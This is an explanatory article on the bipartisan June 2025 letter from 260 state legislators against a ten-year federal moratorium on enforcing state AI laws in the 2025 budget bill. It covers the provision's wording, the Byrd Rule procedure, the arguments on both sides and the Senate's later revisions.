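# The State Legislators' Letter of June 2025 Against a Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws

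## The proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws, May 2025

On 3 June 2025, 260 state legislators, from all 50 states and almost evenly split between the two parties, sent Congress a letter about a provision they wanted removed from a federal budget bill. The provision, which became known as the moratorium, would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence. The House had passed the bill on 22 May, and the Senate was about to take it up.

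The states stood to lose a good deal of AI law. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute, so states were making most of the country's AI rules. On 14 May, the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL, 2025), the bipartisan body that represents the legislatures in Washington, counted about 550 AI bills so far that year, in at least 45 states and Puerto Rico. A few days later, StateScoop's *Attorneys general urge Congress to reject ‘irresponsible’ state AI law moratorium* reported a fuller NCSL tally, in which 48 states and Puerto Rico had introduced bills and 26 states had adopted or enacted at least 75 measures. Every state introduced AI legislation in 2025 as a whole, according to NCSL figures in Governing.

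People who favoured a moratorium used a higher figure. In *1,000 AI Bills*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) counted a thousand bills by 9 May, nearly double NCSL's figure for almost the same date. The two counts presumably used different definitions of "AI bill". On either count, most of the bills had not become law, and many of the existing laws were narrow. For instance, half the states had passed laws on AI deepfakes in political campaigns, according to a count by the watchdog Public Citizen reported in Fortune (2025). Colorado had gone furthest, with a broad 2024 act on AI systems that make consequential decisions about people. Most of the act was due to take effect in February 2026.

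### Preemption without a replacement

Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress usually preempts state laws to replace them with a single national rule. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* gives the example of food labelling, for which Congress created national standards in 1990.

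The moratorium would have suspended state AI laws without replacing them with federal AI rules. General federal law on fraud or discrimination would still have applied to companies using AI, but where a state had written a rule specifically for AI, suspending it would often have left no AI-specific rule at any level of government.

The proposed ban had a partial precedent in the internet tax moratorium that President Clinton signed in 1998, so Obsolete's claim that Congress had "never really done" this before is a little too strong. Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* reported that Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, was already planning an AI bill modeled on that moratorium. Still, pausing certain taxes is a much smaller step than pausing regulation of a whole technology.

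The idea of a moratorium on AI regulation goes back to Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Thierer proposed a "learning period moratorium" in a post on R Street's website in May 2024. A month later, in testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, Thierer (2024) recommended one for "burdensome new AI regulations". In April 2025 he submitted the proposal to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, whose privacy working group had asked for comments. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) would have preferred Congress to preempt state AI rules comprehensively. But he doubted that Congress could agree on what a federal framework should contain, and a time-limited pause would not require that agreement.

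Thierer's pause covered only new rules, whether federal, state or local. The committee's version also covered existing laws, but it applied only to states and their local governments.

It is less clear how the idea got from Thierer's comments into the committee's draft. Technology companies had been asking the White House for preemption since early 2025, and the trade group TechNet had suggested a moratorium on state laws about the most advanced models until national standards existed. Obsolete quotes two anonymous informants, both on the opposing side, whose accounts differ somewhat. A political consultant described a coordinated effort by technology companies, while a lobbyist called the provision a "fluke" that came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and the House member most associated with the provision, had told a conference in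 February that "we can't preempt something with nothing". By May he was defending a text that would preempt state laws without replacing them with federal rules, as a stopgap until Congress could act.

### Why a budget bill

The committee released its text late on Sunday 11 May and began debating and amending it two days later, according to Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025). The moratorium was in the committee's part of H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which contained much of President Trump's tax and spending programme.

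The moratorium was put in H.R. 1 because H.R. 1 was a reconciliation bill. Most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, because a minority can otherwise delay a final vote indefinitely (the filibuster). A reconciliation bill, which is supposed to deal with the budget, needs only a simple majority. Republicans held 53 seats, so they could pass H.R. 1 without votes from outside the party, whereas a separate moratorium bill would have needed at least seven.

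The Byrd Rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, limits what the Senate can pass through reconciliation. Tabin (2025) explains in *Testimony on Behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures* that senators can challenge a provision that has no direct budgetary impact, or whose budgetary effects are merely incidental to a change of policy. According to Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), any senator can begin a challenge by raising a point of order. The presiding officer rules on it with the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's official adviser on procedure. Keeping a provision that fails the test takes 60 votes, the threshold that reconciliation was meant to avoid.

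The committee attached the ban on enforcing state regulations to a spending provision, which made the case for removing it less clear. Section 43201 gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernise its computer systems, partly with commercial AI, and the moratorium followed as subsection (c). Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the committee, defended the ban as a way "to protect the integrity of this project", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The link is thin, because it is hard to see how a Colorado rule about hiring software would endanger an upgrade of the Commerce Department's own computers.

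NASAA (2025), the association of state securities regulators, cited testimony at the markup that the proposal would not qualify under the Byrd Rule. Two Republican senators, John Cornyn of Texas and Bernie Moreno of Ohio, also voiced doubts about making such policy through reconciliation. But Daniel Pietragallo, a former senior assistant attorney general of Colorado, told an IAPP conference that the drafters had tailored the provision narrowly "to get around any objections" and that it had a decent chance of becoming law. Senators later rewrote the provision to tie it more closely to federal spending.

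### What section 43201(c) would have done

The House changed the wording of the proposed ban between the committee's draft and the version it passed. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) is the draft of 11 May, and AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces the text that the House passed.

Paragraph (1) of the passed text would bar every "State or political subdivision thereof" (including cities and counties) for ten years after enactment from enforcing any of its laws or regulations "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". The draft had covered any law "regulating" those things and did not mention commerce.

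The proposal would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for a decade unless an exemption applied, but legislatures could still have passed such laws. Several accounts from the time, including NCSL's, describe it as a ban on enacting laws too. The difference is small in practice, but it matters for the constitutional argument the states later made.

The ban's reach depended almost entirely on its definitions, which were broad. The drafters took their definition of "artificial intelligence" from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". In a letter of 20 May, members of the California Legislature (2025) observed that this describes spell-check, spam filters and robot vacuums as well as chatbots and self-driving cars. The definition of "automated decision system" was broader still.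 It covered any computation that draws on AI, machine learning, data analytics or "statistical modeling" and produces a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, "to materially influence or replace human decision making". Because statistical modelling counts, a lender's conventional credit score would seem to qualify, even if it uses nothing that most people would call AI.

Paragraph (2) listed what states could go on enforcing. The first exemption had three parts:

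- The law's "primary purpose and effect" had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI, to help people deploy or operate it, or to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement so as to ease its adoption.
- The law could not impose any "substantive" requirement on AI, whether about design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, tax or anything else, unless federal law imposed the requirement or a generally applicable law imposed it equally on non-AI systems with comparable functions.
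- Any fee or bond had to be reasonable and based on cost, and had to treat AI like comparable technology.

The passed text added a second exemption, for any provision "to the extent that" violating it "carries a criminal penalty". A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would protect enforcement of laws against child sexual abuse material.

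The first exemption joined its three parts with "and", so on a literal reading a law had to meet all three. An ordinary consumer protection statute would fail the first part because its primary purpose is not to promote AI, even though it treats AI and non-AI products alike. Yet people on both sides understood such laws to be exempt. Tabin, an opponent, treated generally applicable laws as exempt in their own right, and Obernolte told a House hearing that states would be "free" to use consumer protection laws that do not target AI. A court would have had to choose between the literal reading and this shared understanding.

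On any reading, the exemptions favoured laws that promote AI, and a state could not have enforced AI-specific rules through civil penalties, which is how most state technology regulation works. Pietragallo thought the ban would stop Colorado from enforcing its AI Act and the right to opt out of automated decisions in its general privacy law. He thought a state might get round the ban by suing over the same conduct as an unfair or deceptive practice and leaving the words "automated decision making" out of the complaint.

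Whether the ban covered data centres was less certain. The passed text defined an "artificial intelligence system" to include any hardware or utility that operates even partly by using AI, and NCSL warned the committee that states would lose control over permitting and siting. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* argues that an exemption for laws streamlining zoning makes little sense unless the ban covered physical buildings. That is a fair inference from the wording, but it comes from an opponent's 2026 report aimed at Republican candidates, and the passed text never mentions data centres.

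### The House vote

Several attempts to remove the moratorium failed. During a markup that ran for more than 26 hours, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, moved to strike it and lost by 24 votes to 29. The committee then approved the communications part of the bill, including the moratorium, by 29 to 24, as Axios (2025) reported. On 16 May the House Budget Committee voted down the whole package, but Republican leaders revived it within days. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, also tried and failed to strike the moratorium in the Rules Committee. On 22 May the House passed H.R. 1 by 215 to 214, with only Republicans voting in favour.

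That vote is poor evidence of what the House thought about state AI laws. The bill ran to more than a thousand pages, and its effects on taxes and spending drew far more attention. At least one member who voted for it, the Georgia Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene, said she had not known about the moratorium section, which filled parts of two pages. StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation* quotes her post on X from 3 June, the day of the state legislators' letter: "I would have voted NO if I had known this was in there." The bill passed by one vote, so her switch alone would have defeated it.

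### The first objections from the states

State officials had noticed the moratorium sooner. In the week of the markup, NCSL wrote to the committee to express "strong opposition", calling the moratorium an infringement of the states' authority and a breach of the Byrd Rule. The previous August, its members had unanimously resolved that federal AI law should set minimum protections and that states should be free to add to them.

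On 16 May, 40 attorneys general, from 37 states, the District of Columbia and two territories, wrote to Congress to oppose the measure. The attorneys general of Tennessee, Colorado, New Hampshire and Vermont led the letter, according to the Tennessee office's release, *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025). Attorneys general enforce most state consumer law, and they called the measure "sweeping and wholly destructive" of reasonable state efforts. They objected in particular that the bill offered no scheme to replace the laws it would set aside. Three days later, more than 140 organisations also wrote to Congress to oppose it, in a letter reproduced in the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy nonprofit that would help organise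 the June letter, was among the signers.

California legislators made the fullest constitutional case in their letter of 20 May, which was also bipartisan. They relied on *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that kept states from authorising sports betting. The Court held that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order state legislatures to refrain from legislating. The Californians argued that the moratorium was such an order because it regulated no AI company and only told states not to regulate AI.

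The fit is imperfect because Section 43201 let legislatures pass AI laws but blocked their enforcement. The House also made a late addition of a reference to "interstate commerce", which would have helped anyone defending the provision as a normal use of federal power. The Senate removed the provision before a court could rule on it. The same letter conceded that a "patchwork" of differing state rules was undesirable, which was the main complaint of the moratorium's supporters.

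A spokesman for Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who had signed Colorado's AI act, said Polis supported a federal moratorium to give Congress time to find "a true 50-state solution".

On 13 May Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator in Maryland, told Privacy Daily that members of a multistate working group on AI policy were preparing an open letter against the moratorium. Hester was looking for Republicans to sign it, starting with those who had signed the group's previous open letter in December, including Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas representative with an AI bill of his own. Within days Hester, lawmakers from six other states and the New York University professor Gary Marcus had produced a letter calling the moratorium "a major step backwards". Brandon Guffey of South Carolina and Liz Larson of South Dakota led the June letter, and it is unclear whether Hester's effort contributed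 to it.

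## The letter of 3 June 2025: signers, arguments and replies

The state legislators sent their letter to both chambers of Congress on Tuesday 3 June 2025, twelve days after the House vote. The 260 signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, the press release ARI put out that day.

NCSL counts about 7,400 state legislators nationwide, so roughly 3.5% of them signed, or about five per state. Because the signers chose to take part, the letter cannot show what most state legislators thought. NCSL's unanimous resolution of August 2024 is better evidence of that. But the letter did show that opposition to the moratorium crossed party lines, at a time when every House vote for the bill had come from Republicans. The signers split 130 to 129 by party, so the organisers probably recruited with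 balance in mind.

### The lead signers and the organisers

Brandon Guffey, the lead Republican, chaired a committee on AI regulation in South Carolina. He had also campaigned for the Take It Down Act, a federal law of May 2025 that bans publishing intimate images, including those made with AI, without the consent of the person shown. The Transparency Coalition's *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* reports that President Trump had praised him for that work a few weeks before the letter. The praise probably made it harder to dismiss the letter as an attack on the president's bill.

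Liz Larson, the lead Democrat, was the minority leader in South Dakota's Senate. The news site Common Dreams reported that she had sponsored a bill requiring transparency about deepfakes in political advertisements before elections, and that the bill passed with votes from both parties. Both lead signers also signed the successor letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a year later.

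Neither Guffey nor Larson opposed the technology or federal law outright. Guffey told the Washington Post that "the last thing I want to do is stifle innovation", but doubted that Congress could constitutionally take away the states' power to protect their citizens. Larson told the same paper that a moratorium might be understandable "if there was a better alternative" at the federal level.

Five advocacy groups organised the letter:

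- ARI
- Common Sense Media, which works on children and media
- Encode, a youth-led group on AI policy
- Mothers Against Media Addiction
- the Transparency Coalition

The Transparency Coalition's account names no single leader of the effort, but a year later StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* credited ARI with leading it. Common Sense Media, Encode and ARI were also the first signers listed on a separate letter in which organisations asked the Senate to strike the ban.

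The groups could probably present their objection more effectively as that of elected officials from both parties. ARI's president, Brad Carson, did this the same day when he described the letter as a message from "lawmakers from every state in the country". The legislators probably gained a national campaign that few of them could have run alone. ARI's *GOP state lawmakers push back on AI law moratorium* publicised a press conference that Guffey and seven other Republican state legislators attended while the provision was still pending. So the letter did not arise spontaneously from the legislatures, but the signers also had an obvious interest of their own, since the moratorium would have made much of their work on AI unenforceable.

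### Harms that voters were already reporting

The signers wrote that they "regularly hear from constituents about the rise of online harms". Their examples were new threats to young people online, AI-generated scams aimed at older people, and pressure on workers and creators.

Supporters of the ban replied that existing law already covered such harms. Alliance for the Future (2025), an advocacy group that favours rapid AI development, had written to Senate leaders on 28 May that states could go on enforcing technology-neutral laws on consumer protection, civil rights and public safety. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a set of questions and answers updated on the day of the legislators' letter, Frazier and Thierer (2025) extended the list to include laws on defective products and the ordinary right to sue for damages. They quoted Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission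 under President Biden, as saying there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

This is a good reply for scams, since tricking a pensioner out of their savings is fraud whether the caller is a person or a machine. The reply is much weaker where older law does not clearly forbid the conduct. For example, ordinary fraud law may not require a company to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot. Utah passed a law in 2024 requiring this disclosure in some circumstances. The Alliance also described the ban as stopping only "new AI-specific state laws", but the House text would have blocked the enforcement of existing ones too.

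### States as laboratories

The signers called the states "laboratories of democracy", a common American phrase meaning that one state can try a policy and others, or Congress, can learn from the result. They wrote that a ban would freeze the search for good AI rules "at a time when experimentation is vital".

On 9 June a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the country's main business lobby, sent the Senate's leaders a letter supporting the moratorium. More than 100 business groups signed it, most of them state and local chambers of commerce. They argued that one state's experiment affects other states because companies want to sell a single product nationwide. Companies therefore design it to satisfy the states that regulate, and customers in states that chose not to regulate get the restricted product too.

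This is a serious objection, because the idea of states as laboratories depends on other states being free to watch and then choose. Frazier and Thierer applied the objection to two pending bills, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act and a similar one in Illinois, which would have required AI developers to report on their safety practices and undergo outside audits. In IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state level powers*, OpenAI lawyer Ben Rossen called the patchwork of state privacy laws "manageable" because those laws share most of their concepts, but thought a patchwork of rules for the most advanced models would be "really damaging".

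The objection is stronger against some state laws than others. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a state rule on how to train or test that model is in effect a national rule. A rule about what a California clinic tells its patients, or how a South Dakota candidate labels an advertisement, has little effect in other states. The Chamber's coalition did not distinguish between the two kinds of rule and supported a ban that covered both. Frazier and Thierer answered that states could still experiment with technology-neutral laws. They could, but those experiments would not show whether AI-specific rules work.

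The coalition also repeated the count of more than 1,000 AI bills, which The Spokesman-Review was attributing to NCSL by mid-June. But a bill imposes no compliance costs until it becomes law. MultiState's *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* counted 99 AI laws passed in 2024 and 61 in 2025 by mid-May. A small firm that sells in every state might still find 160 laws in a year and a half a lot to track, but that is a much smaller problem than tracking 1,000.

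The coalition's evidence about small firms was weaker. It cited a Chamber report from September 2024, according to which a quarter of small business owners were not using AI tools because of legal or compliance worries. The report came out well before Colorado's AI act was due to take effect, and the worries could just as easily have been about copyright, privacy or federal law as about state laws.

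### The pace of Congress

The signers argued that state and local governments are "more nimble in their response than Congress and federal ...". Supporters of the ban hardly disputed this, but they complained that the states were moving too fast. Obernolte had told a House committee in March that Congress had "a limited amount of legislative runway" before the states got too far ahead, StateScoop reported. Like Obernolte, the Chamber's coalition and the Alliance defended the moratorium as a stopgap.

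The argument would have been stronger for a shorter pause. Stopgaps normally end when the permanent measure is ready, but the moratorium had a fixed ten-year term and did not require Congress to act in that time. Congress could have replaced it with a federal law at any point, as Frazier and Thierer noted. But AI companies would have had less reason to want a federal law while state rules were suspended.

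A bipartisan group of senators published a roadmap for AI policy in 2024, but it led to no legislation. Giovanni Capriglione, whose AI bill had just passed the Texas legislature, told IAPP that Congress was "still quite a ways away" from a law that would protect people in Texas.

The signers also pointed to the "long absence of federal action to address privacy and social media harms". They feared that Congress would fail to act on AI too, with the states barred from filling the gap. Frazier and Thierer drew the opposite lesson from the history of the internet. They thought the industry grew because Congress held back from regulating it and stopped the states from obstructing it. They cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which overrode state and local barriers to offering telecommunications services, and the 1998 moratorium on internet taxes. They also cited the Airline Deregulation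 Act of 1978, which barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services.

These precedents show that Congress sometimes preempts state law without writing new rules to replace it, but they are less helpful on safety. The 1978 act left the Federal Aviation Administration in charge of deciding whether aeroplanes were fit to fly, and the 1996 act left telephone companies under the Federal Communications Commission. AI had no comparable federal regulator. The signers also disputed that the hands-off approach to the internet had been a success, since they counted the effects of social media on children among its results.

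Some of the disagreement was about this provision, not preemption in general. Carson said there was "room for a debate" on preempting a targeted set of state AI laws if Congress passed a federal framework at the same time, but objected that the moratorium was too broad and offered no such framework. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel 2025), a white paper ARI published three days later, went further and accepted that preemption "is not necessarily harmful" and could spare small companies high compliance costs. The legislators' own request was also narrow. They asked Congress to reject preemption "in this year's reconciliation package" and offered to work with federal lawmakers on AI, which left room for a later deal.

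### Competition with China

Supporters also argued that differing state rules would slow American companies as they competed with foreign ones, particularly Chinese ones. Ted Cruz, who took up the provision in the Senate, called it necessary for American leadership in AI.

The argument about competition with China does not directly rebut any of the signers' arguments, but it could outweigh them if state laws placed a large enough burden on American developers. It is most plausible for rules like those in the New York and Illinois bills, which would apply to the companies that build the most advanced models. Even for those rules, the Chamber's coalition and the Alliance gave no example of a state law that had caused an American company to lose ground to a Chinese one. California had passed more AI legislation than most states and was still home to many of the leading companies. The connection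 with China is hard to see for laws on election deepfakes or messages to patients.

### Which laws the ban would have stopped

The signers' most specific claim was that the ban would halt existing laws. They listed four kinds: laws that make AI more transparent to consumers, set rules for government purchases of technology, protect patients, and defend artists and creators. They added that the effects would reach beyond AI development. Supporters replied that the ban would not affect technology-neutral laws, and IAPP's *Policy analysis US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* gave much the same interpretation of the draft.

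Three laws show how far each side was right. For each, a court would have had to decide first whether the law regulated AI or automated decisions, and then whether any exemption in the House text covered it.

An ordinary consumer fraud statute, which forbids deceiving customers and does not mention AI, would very probably have survived the moratorium. The exemptions might not have protected it if read literally, but a court might never have needed to consider them. Frazier and Thierer point out that courts often presume that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers unless it clearly says so. Lawyers disagree about whether this presumption applies when a statute expressly preempts state law, as this one would have. If it does, a court could hold that a general ban on fraud does not "regulate" AI.

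The moratorium would almost certainly have made California's AB 3030, passed in 2024, unenforceable. The law requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI has written a message to them about their care, and to explain how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed are exempt. The duty applies only to AI, it does not come from federal law, and the state enforces it mainly through licensing and medical boards rather than criminal prosecution. Haykel judged that an Illinois law on AI in hiring would "likely" be void for similar reasons, since it restricts how employers use AI and makes them disclose that use.

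Tennessee's ELVIS Act, also passed in 2024, is harder to classify. It extended the state's protection of a person's name, photograph and likeness to the voice, so that singers could act against AI clones of their voices. Its basic rule against using someone's voice without permission applies to both human impersonators and software, so a court could well have treated it as generally applicable.

But the act also makes people liable for distributing technology whose main purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. That part does not single out AI either, but almost every voice-cloning tool uses AI. A court might therefore have found no comparable non-AI product that the law treated the same way, and blocked that part while leaving the rest. The House's exemption for criminal penalties would have preserved any prosecutions, but not the civil lawsuits that an artist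 would mostly rely on.

So supporters were broadly right about general laws, and the signers were right that the ban would have stopped some AI-specific protections they named. The main dispute was over comprehensive privacy laws, because many of them let people opt out of automated profiling. Haykel rated the Texas privacy law "possibly" void for that reason. Steve Elkins, a Democratic representative who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, thought its profiling rules would probably be blocked even though they never mention AI. Collin Walke, a former Democratic legislator who had worked on privacy in Oklahoma, expected such laws to survive, partly because most companies already complied with them and had little reason to sue. In The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, thought it reasonable to read the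 exemptions as sparing privacy law but warned against counting on courts to agree.

Frazier and Thierer advised states to avoid the problem by drafting laws carefully. Instead of passing a law against AI discrimination in lending, a state could strengthen its anti-discrimination rules for "all automated decision-making systems" used in lending. This advice was risky because automated decision systems were one of the three things the moratorium covered. Such a law might have survived only if a court found that it treated these systems the same as simpler software outside the moratorium's definition, such as a fixed checklist.

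The signers' argument about government purchasing was weaker. Haykel, whose employer had helped organise the letter, thought the moratorium was unlikely to block laws in California and New Hampshire on how state agencies use AI, because they did not seem to regulate AI in interstate commerce. Rules about buying AI from outside companies were at greater risk. Haykel thought a Maine law on facial surveillance might be void in part because it limits agreements between public bodies and third parties.

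The consumer group Public Citizen estimated that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 state laws, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving vehicles, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Public Citizen opposed the moratorium, and any such total depends on how a court would have read the exemptions. For example, the House text would have let states keep enforcing deepfake bans that carried criminal penalties, but the Senate Commerce Committee's version of 5 June dropped that exemption.

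## From the letter to the Senate's 99–1 vote, June to July 2025

On 5 June, two days after the letter, the Senate Commerce Committee released its own version of the moratorium, put forward by its chairman, Ted Cruz. The House bill would have stopped every state from enforcing its AI laws. The Senate version kept the ten-year term but made the pause a condition of receiving federal broadband money. Most of the argument over the next four weeks was therefore about a text that the 260 signers had not seen.

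### The broadband condition

The money came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. BEAD had $42.45 billion, and the bill would have added $500 million that states could also spend on AI infrastructure. Cruz tied the moratorium to this spending because the House's ban would probably have failed the Byrd Rule, as Inside Global Tech (2025) explained. A condition on a grant is at least part of a spending decision, while the House's ban accompanied spending but was not a condition of it.

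A version of the text from later in June called the moratorium a "temporary pause" and set aside $25 million of the new money for the Commerce Department to negotiate bulk discounts on AI infrastructure. People familiar with the talks told Axios (2025) that the set-aside helped the provision through review by the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough. Democratic staff added that an official cost estimate now showed parts of the section having a small effect on the budget. On 21 June, news came that MacDonough had accepted the provision, which meant it could pass with a simple majority.

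The two sides still disagreed about how much money a state would risk by enforcing its AI laws. Cruz said only the new $500 million was at stake, while Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said it was the whole $42 billion. The new money was little more than 1% of the existing program, so a state that valued its AI laws could have turned it down. If Cantwell was right, the condition would have worked much like the House's nationwide ban, because few states could have given up their entire broadband grant.

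Both readings had some basis in the text. The federal government had already committed all of BEAD's original money to states and territories, though they still needed approval to spend it. As Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) explains, the bill would have let the Commerce Department take back a state's money if the state took any of the new funding and then broke the moratorium. Cruz's office accepted that older funds could be at risk in that case, but stressed that no state had to take the new money. Cantwell replied that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless the state took it.

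In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025), lawyers at the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, thought a court would most likely read the text as covering all $42.45 billion. They also pointed out that the text did not make loss of the grant the only penalty. It said that a state covered by the condition may not "enforce" its AI laws, so an AI company could probably have asked a court to block enforcement. In that case, a state that took the money could not have accepted a financial penalty and kept enforcing its laws. They argued that giving such rights to companies outside the grant agreement was hard to defend as a necessary condition of federal spending.

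MacDonough reopened her review and met Cruz and Cantwell on the evening of 25 June. Cantwell told reporters the next day that the parliamentarian wanted a rewrite. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who opposed the moratorium, called the second review "unusual but wonderful" in Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025).

On 27 June Senate Democrats announced MacDonough's decision that the provision could stay in the bill if its conditions covered only the new $500 million, as Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported. Cruz presented the same advice as an approval of the text and declared, "The issue is settled." The issue remained unsettled because the revised amendment he brought to the floor three days later still allowed the Commerce Department to take back "grant funds" from a state that accepted new money and broke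 the pause, without limiting this to the new funds.

The broadband condition got the moratorium past the parliamentarian but made it harder to defend politically. It gave senators from rural states a reason to worry about the moratorium even if they cared little about AI law. Axios concluded that the tactic had "backfired".

### State officials respond to the Senate text

State legislators renewed their objections once the provision involved broadband money. On 24 June NCSL's officers wrote to the Senate's leaders, urging them to reject the provision and work with the states "without coercion or federal overreach". The signers included NCSL's president, Utah state senator Wayne Harper, a Republican, and Illinois state representative Marcus Evans, a Democrat, according to Raw Story's *'Reject this': State lawmakers beg Congress to ditch key megabill provision*. NCSL repeated its opposition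 in the final week, after Cruz offered to soften the text.

Two days after NCSL's letter, six organisations of state and local officials, including the Council of State Governments and the National League of Cities, sent a joint letter to the leaders of both chambers. In the copy published by NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, the organisations warned that the condition would penalise rural and underserved communities in particular. They also asked Congress to oppose "any future attempts" to preempt state and local AI rules, whereas the 260 legislators had asked only that preemption be removed from that year's budget bill.

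Republican state legislators meanwhile made the case to their own party. Americans for Responsible Innovation publicised their press conference, which took place on a Thursday after the Senate had added the broadband condition. Brandon Guffey, who had led the June letter, appeared with Republicans from Utah, Ohio, Tennessee, Wisconsin and Montana. One of them, the Montana state senator Barry Usher, also signed NCSL's letter.

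The two Wisconsin participants, Dan Knodl and Shannon Zimmerman, led a separate letter from 24 state representatives and nine state senators of both parties, a quarter of the legislature. WisPolitics' *Wisconsin lawmakers oppose federal ban on state AI legislation* describes that letter as a response to the House package, so it may have preceded the Senate text. Wisconsin's Republican U.S. senator, Ron Johnson, was among the moratorium's leading opponents by late June, but it is unclear whether the legislators influenced him.

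Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote to the state's two US senators, Cruz and John Cornyn, on 30 June, the day before the vote. Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a broad AI law, and Paxton warned that the moratorium would leave the state's work on child protection, privacy and discrimination "rendered moot", The Dallas Express reported. Cornyn already had doubts before she wrote. The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) reported that he had raised the effect on the new Texas law with reporters the previous Thursday. Paxton's letter was also politically awkward because her husband, the state's attorney general, was challenging Cornyn for the party's nomination.

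The most prominent intervention was a letter to the Senate from 17 Republican governors, a majority of the party's governors. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, President Trump's former press secretary, led it. The governors objected to "a provision that takes away states' powers to protect our citizens" and, like the legislators, asked Congress to let states act as laboratories of democracy. That phrase is common, so its use doesn't show that they borrowed it from the June letter.

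The governors' states, which Venzke (2025) lists in a letter to senators for the American Civil Liberties Union, include Tennessee and Missouri, whose senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley opposed the moratorium, and South Dakota, Senate majority leader John Thune's home state. Republican senators probably found the governors harder to ignore than advocacy groups, because the governors wanted the rest of Trump's bill to pass. Governor Sanders later called the removal of the moratorium a win for the bill.

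### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

By 27 June the moratorium was in danger of being struck on the Senate floor. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted for an amendment to strike it, they would need only four Republicans for a majority. The Texas Tribune (2025) named four as the moratorium's most ardent Republican opponents: Blackburn, Hawley, Johnson and Rand Paul of Kentucky. If Cruz could win back one of them and hold everyone else, the vote would be tied and the amendment would fail.

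Blackburn had appeared with Cantwell and two state attorneys general on 18 June to oppose the moratorium, but Cruz could try to address her specific concerns. She wanted to safeguard children online and Tennessee's musicians, who relied on the state's ELVIS Act for protection against AI copies of their voices. Over the weekend of 28 and 29 June, she and Cruz agreed on a revised text, amendment 2602, which the Congressional Record (2025) prints in full.

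The amendment cut the pause from ten years to five. It also named kinds of generally applicable law that states could keep enforcing, including laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It made clear that a general law could qualify without promoting AI, which the House text had left ambiguous.

But the exemption protected only laws that address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The Institute for Law and AI argued that the ELVIS Act would probably fail this test, because its costs fall almost entirely on AI companies. The institute thought the test applied to the whole list of exempted laws, rather than only to the last item, common law made by judges. It cited the comma before the qualification, and argued that it made little sense to worry about common law, which is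 inherently general, placing a special burden on AI.

This objection was reasonable, though perhaps not conclusive. A court might have hesitated to decide that Congress had named laws on voice and likeness as examples of protected laws and then removed the protection later in the same sentence. Even so, states would have had to defend their laws in court first. A coalition of more than 130 organisations argued more broadly that many recent state laws burden AI systems by design, because states wrote them specifically to deal with algorithms and AI.

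Opposition to the new wording emerged within a day. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* collects statements from unions, songwriters, child-safety groups and two organisers of the June letter (ARI and Common Sense Media). The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, considered the compromise worse than the original in one respect, because it subjected even long-standing common law to the burden test.

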